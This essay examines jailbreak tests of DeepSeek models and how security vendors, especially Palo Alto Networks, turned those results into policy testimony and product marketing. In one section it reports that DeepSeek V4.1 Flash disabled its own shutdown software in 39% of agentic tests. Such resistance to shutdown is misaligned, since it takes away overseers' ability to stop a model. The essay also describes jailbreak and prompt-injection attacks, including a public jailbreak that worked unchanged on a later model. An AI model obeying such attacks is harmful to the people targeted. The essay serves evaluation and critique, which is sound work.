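The errors grew as the findings entered policy debate. Besides reversing Cisco's figures, CSIS wrote that criminals were 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than other AI models. That number presumably comes from Enkrypt's test, which compared harmful output from R1 and o1 and did not study criminals. CSIS recommended that the US government ban DeepSeek, partly because of Chinese access to users' data, a concern that doesn't depend on the jailbreak figures. It also cited evidence of actual criminal use, which the laboratory tests did not provide.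 Researchers at the security company Check Point had confirmed that criminals were using DeepSeek to write password-stealing software.

DeepSeek did not respond to Axios, and did not immediately respond to Dyos (2025) for *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, a *Fortune* article about the Cisco test. The nearest thing to a reply is the safety section of its technical paper, where DeepSeek acknowledges that open models carry a risk of misuse and advises developers to add a filter like its own.

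Some of the sharpest criticism of the tests came from readers of Cisco's post. One accused Cisco of drawing conclusions too early about a research model not meant for commercial use. Others asked for enough detail to repeat the test, or argued that a model's willingness to answer doesn't endanger the person using it. That last objection is partly right, because a jailbreak mainly threatens the people the attacker goes on to harm. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a model unsafe for an ordinary user.

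### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026. CAISI evaluated it that month but published results only on its abilities and cost. FAR.AI tested its safeguards in May and found the near-total failure described earlier. V4 Pro refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly, so a test that used only direct requests would have been misleading about its safety. One of the successful jailbreaks was a public one written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's official online service for developers, so, unlike Unit 42, they didn't have to guess how a hosted version would respond. *Security Stress Test* reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

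In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, appeared more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese models it tested, including DeepSeek V4. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, and the American models with their filters on. It warned that the hosted versions might behave differently, a caution that Unit 42's article does not include.

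Two Chinese organisations have since published evaluations of newer versions. Fangcun AI ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 versions on several tests. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, since nobody was trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

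The most thorough assessment is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. Published in late November, it covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August. Stan reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) that Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. The assessment consisted of 36 evaluations, seven of them on resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

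Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April one, and less capable of dangerous tasks than the leading models. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, under jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. External guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

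## From a jailbroken model to a risk for a company

Palo Alto Networks used Unit 42's results to argue that organisations need more control over the AI their people use. The argument has four premises:

1. People can jailbreak language models, including popular new ones.
2. Employees and software developers adopt new models faster than anyone vets them.
3. This endangers the organisation.
4. Monitoring and controlling the use of AI reduces the danger.

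All four appear in Oswal's (2025) advice to customers in *DeepSeek's Rise Shows AI Security Remains a Moving Target*. He wrote that complete protection against jailbreaking is hard to guarantee, but that organisations can monitor how their staff use language models, and "this becomes crucial when employees are using unauthorized third-party LLMs". Unit 42 used the same sentence in its study of AI websites. Oswal did not explain why a model that a stranger can jailbreak would harm a company whose staff use it for ordinary work.

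The premise about jailbreaking is sound, but the other three are less certain. UKTN (2025) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a jailbreak that works on almost any request now took several hours instead of minutes. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described needing about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. Part of the difference is that his team already knew about the faster attack.

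### How fast companies adopt new models

Palo Alto Networks reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek traffic across its platform had risen by 1,800% after the release of R1. The company gave no baseline, so the increase could have been from 100 visits a day to 1,900 or from one million to 19 million. The baseline may have been low, since few people outside the AI industry had heard of DeepSeek before January. The figure shows a sudden burst of interest, but not how many employees used DeepSeek for work or what they typed into it.

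The company also observed a 26% "block rate" for DeepSeek's chatbot between 1 January and 10 February. It did not say whether this was a share of visits, users or customers. If it was a share of visits, about three-quarters got through, though some employers may have approved the tool. The figure suggests that many organisations reacted within weeks, faster than the premise implies.

Palo Alto Networks' broader data provides better evidence. *The State of Generative AI* (2025), a report by the company, counted an average of 66 generative AI applications per organisation and classed 10% of them as high risk. The report covers about 7,000 customers, according to CTech, the English-language site of the newspaper Calcalist. Usage tended to jump when developers launched or updated a model. Few organisations are likely to have vetted 66 applications thoroughly, though the count alone doesn't prove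 this.

Independent research points the same way. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* presents a survey for Germany's labour ministry in which more than 60% of employees used AI at work, many of them though their employer had not introduced it. ZEW is an economic research institute with no security products to sell. In *How to tackle the rising threat of shadow AI* (2025), Philippa Cogswell, who runs Unit 42 in Asia Pacific and Japan, described the same pattern as a security problem. She warned that workers were creating vulnerabilities by trying out and deploying models without formal approval.

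Developers can switch models even faster than other staff. Oswal pointed out that replacing one company's model with another's in software usually takes a few lines of code, and that more than 500 variants of DeepSeek's model were already available to download. The premise about adoption is therefore probably right, though the two DeepSeek figures add little support for it.

### Three risks that need different defences

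The claimed danger to a company includes three separate risks: criminals may use a model against the company, someone may manipulate the company's own AI application, and employees may send confidential data to an outside service.

Criminals can use a jailbroken model against any company, even one that doesn't use the model itself. A bank that bans DeepSeek from its network can still receive phishing emails written with it. Unit 42's tests are most relevant to this risk, since most of its scenarios involved malicious code, hacking or phishing. The researchers acknowledged that much of the material was already online, and they didn't measure how much a model helps people use it. A proper test would compare what novices achieve with a jailbroken model to what they achieve with a search engine.

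iTnews Asia's *How cybercriminals are exploiting LLMs to harm your business* gives a more specific reason for concern. Language models are poor at inventing new kinds of malicious software, the article explains, but very good at rewriting existing code so that security products no longer recognise it. A search engine can't do that. But criminals who want this help from an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so stronger built-in safeguards would only partly reduce the risk.

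The jailbreak tests are relevant, however, when someone manipulates a company's own AI application. If a shop builds its customer service chatbot on a model that is easy to jailbreak, a customer could make the chatbot produce offensive text and publish it. iTnews Asia is right to urge companies to deal with such weaknesses before they build open-source models into their business. But the shop's content filters matter at least as much, and Unit 42 tested a DeepSeek model without any.

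The harm could be much greater if the application can read company records or take actions. Techzine, discussing a later Unit 42 study that used requests about explosives, considered it far more likely that an attacker would persuade an AI agent to leak or delete data, or infect it with ransomware. An attacker could do this through prompt injection. Unit 42's jailbreak tests didn't cover that, but they may still hint at how vulnerable a model is to it. In the US government's 2025 evaluation, the DeepSeek model that was much easier to jailbreak than its American rivals was also much easier to hijack. But one comparison is not enough to show that the two weaknesses usually occur together.

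Audrey Adeline of the browser security firm SquareX told Higgins (2025) that jailbreaking a company's approved AI agent from within requires a malicious insider. She thought well-meaning employees who use AI agents were the larger threat. SquareX also sells security products, but her distinction is useful because most employees have no reason to attack a tool that helps them with their work.

The jailbreak tests don't measure the third risk, that employees will send confidential data to an outside service. An employee can paste a customer list into a model that refuses every harmful request as easily as into one that refuses none. Palo Alto Networks named compliance and the use of customers' data for training among the top risk factors that its own product had identified for DeepSeek, but it did not name jailbreaking. The company's strongest evidence of harm to organisations also concerns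 data. It reported in *The State of Generative AI* that the average monthly number of data security incidents involving generative AI had grown 2.5-fold in 2025, reaching 14% of all data security incidents.

This difference matters most for companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If the system has no outside connections, no data goes to DeepSeek, and an employee who jailbreaks the model would mostly get text they could have found elsewhere. A private tool that summarises internal documents is therefore less risky than DeepSeek's public chatbot, even though the downloaded model lacks the chatbot's content filter. Running the model in-house does add other risks, such as downloading a copy that someone has tampered with.

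### Whether the recommended controls would help

Oswal recommended four steps for managing new models and mentioned AI Runtime Security in three of them. This Palo Alto Networks product inspects the inputs and outputs of a company's AI applications.

| Oswal's step | Product named | Risk it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of every model in use across the organisation | AI Runtime Security (free demo) | Data sent outside; manipulated applications |
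| Set a policy on approved and unapproved models | None | Data sent outside; manipulated applications |
| Decide on guardrails for models in production | AI Runtime Security | Manipulated applications |
| Reduce the ways sensitive data can leak | AI Runtime Security | Data loss of either kind |

None of the steps would stop criminals from using a jailbroken model against the company, which is the danger the DeepSeek tests demonstrated most directly. The defences against that danger are mostly conventional, such as filtering email and fixing software flaws quickly.

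The steps are sensible for the other two risks. A company can't protect data in an application it doesn't know about, and Unit 42's earlier tests suggest that strict content filters block most jailbreak attempts. Oswal was also right that a company can't rely on the provider's controls when anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. But he offered no evidence that organisations following the steps had fewer incidents.

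Blocking also has limits. In a survey by the German software company Software AG (2024), 46% of employees who used their own AI tools said they would continue even if their employer banned the tools. If they switch to a personal phone, the company can no longer monitor that use. Palo Alto Networks acknowledged in February 2025 that employees may keep using a banned tool because it is useful, and recommended training alongside technical controls. Giving staff a good approved tool may be more effective than either training or technical controls.

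### The figures in Whitmore's testimony

Whitmore made a version of this argument to the House Committee on Homeland Security in May 2025. In her written testimony, she stated that "80% of public models can be 'jailbroken'", that 50% of employees use AI apps without permission, and that hundreds of malicious models are already in circulation. She introduced all three claims with "Research indicates" and named no source, although she linked to sources for several other figures.

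The closest match is *Fuel AI Growth, Not Risk*, a sales leaflet that Palo Alto Networks produced with Google Cloud to offer a free consultation on AI security. It gives three figures: 50% for employees who use AI without permission and proper controls, 80% for public models that people can "easily" jailbreak, and "100+" for malicious models. The leaflet gives no sources either. It has no date, so it could have come before or after the testimony.

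The 50% figure probably began with Software AG, which announced in October 2024 that half of all employees were using "shadow AI". According to Silicon's *Mass Phenomenon*, the survey covered 6,000 knowledge workers, people who mainly work with information, in the United States, Britain and Germany. "Half of all employees" was already too broad, because the survey left out workers such as shop assistants, drivers and nurses.

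The underlying number is also uncertain. Software AG's *Chasing Shadows* (2024) states that 75% of knowledge workers use AI and that more than 50% of them use personal tools or others that their company didn't issue. Half of 75% is only about 38% of all knowledge workers. For that share to reach 50%, two-thirds of AI users would have to use such tools. This is compatible with "more than 50%", but the white paper doesn't give the exact figure.

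The wording changed as the figure spread. The white paper refers to tools that the company did not issue. The headline of SecurityWeek's *The Shadow AI Surge*, from the spring of 2025, calls them "unapproved", and Whitmore told Congress that employees used them "without permission". An employer may be happy for staff to use a tool that it didn't supply. If Software AG was her source, the evidence supports the weaker claim that about 40% to 50% of office workers in three countries used AI tools that their company didn't supply.

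The 80% figure has no known published source, though it resembles two other numbers. Deceptive Delight succeeded in 80.6% of attempts on the most vulnerable of the eight models in Unit 42's study, but that is a share of attempts on one model, not of models. The UK institute attacked four of the five models (80%) in its 2024 evaluation, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that all four proved highly vulnerable, which is 100% of the models attacked.

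The 80% figure is probably too low if taken literally. Unit 42 jailbroke all eight models in the Deceptive Delight study and all 17 websites in a later one, and the UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. A figure below 100% makes sense only if it counts models that meet some threshold, such as being jailbroken within an hour or in half of attempts. The leaflet's word "easily" implies a threshold but doesn't define it, and the testimony omits the word. Most models can be jailbroken, as the claim suggests, but the 80% figure adds almost no information without a defined threshold.

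According to the official transcript, Whitmore left both figures out of her spoken statement, no committee member asked about them, and nobody at the hearing challenged them. She did say she was "very concerned" that widespread use of AI would give attackers more to target. Representative Andrew Garbarino then asked how AI products should be secured during development. Three other witnesses answered, but Whitmore did not.

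Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud told the committee that much of AI security "is still the same security", with some new elements. Jack Cable, whose company Corridor sells safeguards for AI coding tools, expected the great majority of weaknesses in AI systems and AI-written code to be of types that engineers have known about for decades. Neither was discussing jailbreaks in particular, and both represented companies with products to sell.

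### Whitmore's remedy and how her emphasis changed

In May 2025, Whitmore recommended an approach called Secure AI by Design, in which an organisation discovers what AI it has, continuously assesses the risks, and protects its systems by detecting and preventing attacks. She said these principles were based on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST. They also match the marketing for a security product that her company, Palo Alto Networks, had launched a month earlier. *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS* (2025) promised that customers could "discover, assess and protect" their AI apps, models, datasets and agents.

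Secure AI by Design is easy to confuse with Secure by Design, a campaign by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that Cable had helped to lead. CISA's campaign asks software makers to remove weaknesses before they sell a product, so that customers have less to do, while Secure AI by Design leaves much of the work to the organisation that uses AI. For jailbreaks, CISA's approach would put more pressure on developers such as DeepSeek to train and filter their models better. Customers have more reason to buy protection under Palo Alto Networks' approach.

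By December 2025 Whitmore had a longer list. Whitmore (2025), in *From Principles to Policy*, her testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services, set out four "imperatives" from a policy document that the company had published the month before, Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI by Design* (2025):

- Organisations should find and govern the outside AI tools that employees use, including unapproved ones.
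- They should check their AI infrastructure and data for weaknesses, which includes scanning models for hidden malicious components.
- They should build security into their own AI applications, test them with simulated attacks and add guardrails.
- They should give AI agents only the access they need and watch for unusual behaviour.

This version separates the risks better than the company's DeepSeek articles did. Whitmore warned about prompt injection, data theft and the difficulty of monitoring agents with older security tools. She did not mention jailbreaking or repeat the 80% or 50% figure.

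The commercial message was more explicit. Whitmore described Secure AI by Design as a strategy and, three sentences later, as a "portfolio" whose components correspond to the company's products. She then recommended that policymakers "champion voluntary Secure AI by Design frameworks" across the financial sector. A lawmaker who followed her advice would have promoted both a general idea and a brand name. She also welcomed a new agreement that makes it easier for federal agencies to buy the company's AI security platform.

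In her interview with Jackson in November 2026, Whitmore focused on attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws. She said Palo Alto Networks' research had found 14,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and she expected many more. She had seen familiar attacks at greater speed and scale, but no "revolutionary types of attacks". This somewhat supports Unit 42's argument that AI can be dangerous without providing anything new, though she was not talking about jailbroken models.

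She recommended using AI to find flaws before attackers do, isolating systems that an organisation can't fix in time, and cutting detection and response times to under ten minutes. These measures address criminals' use of AI, which Oswal's four steps did not. Her other main concern was what she called "agents gone wild" inside companies. Her advice on this still began with visibility, which meant knowing which models and connections an organisation has and what its agents do with them.

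### What the commercial interest changes

Oswal's article and both of Whitmore's testimonies describe a risk and then present Palo Alto Networks' products as part of the answer. In May 2025, right after proposing a remedy, Whitmore mentioned the company's plan to buy Protect AI, an AI security firm. The company's interest was clear in each case, since Oswal's article appeared on its blog and Whitmore testified as one of its executives.

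Unit 42's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and others have confirmed its basic finding about jailbreaks. Keysight reproduced Deceptive Delight, and Cisco, FAR.AI and the US government jailbroke DeepSeek models with their own methods. FAR.AI and the government evaluators had no competing security product to sell.

Palo Alto Networks' commercial interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check. Only the company has the traffic data behind the 1,800% and 26% figures, and nobody can examine the 80% figure without knowing its source. All three appeared in material that supported the case for the company's products, so they deserve less weight than Unit 42's published experiments.

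It may also have affected which remedies received attention. The simplest response to a model that is easy to jailbreak is to choose a better-defended one, at least for applications open to the public. Oswal recommended a process for vetting models but didn't suggest comparing how well they resist jailbreaks. He took no position on whether companies should avoid DeepSeek.

Palo Alto Networks has data from thousands of customers, so it is well placed to provide the missing evidence. It could compare organisations that block or filter new AI tools with similar ones that do not, and publish how many data leaks and hijacked applications each group had.
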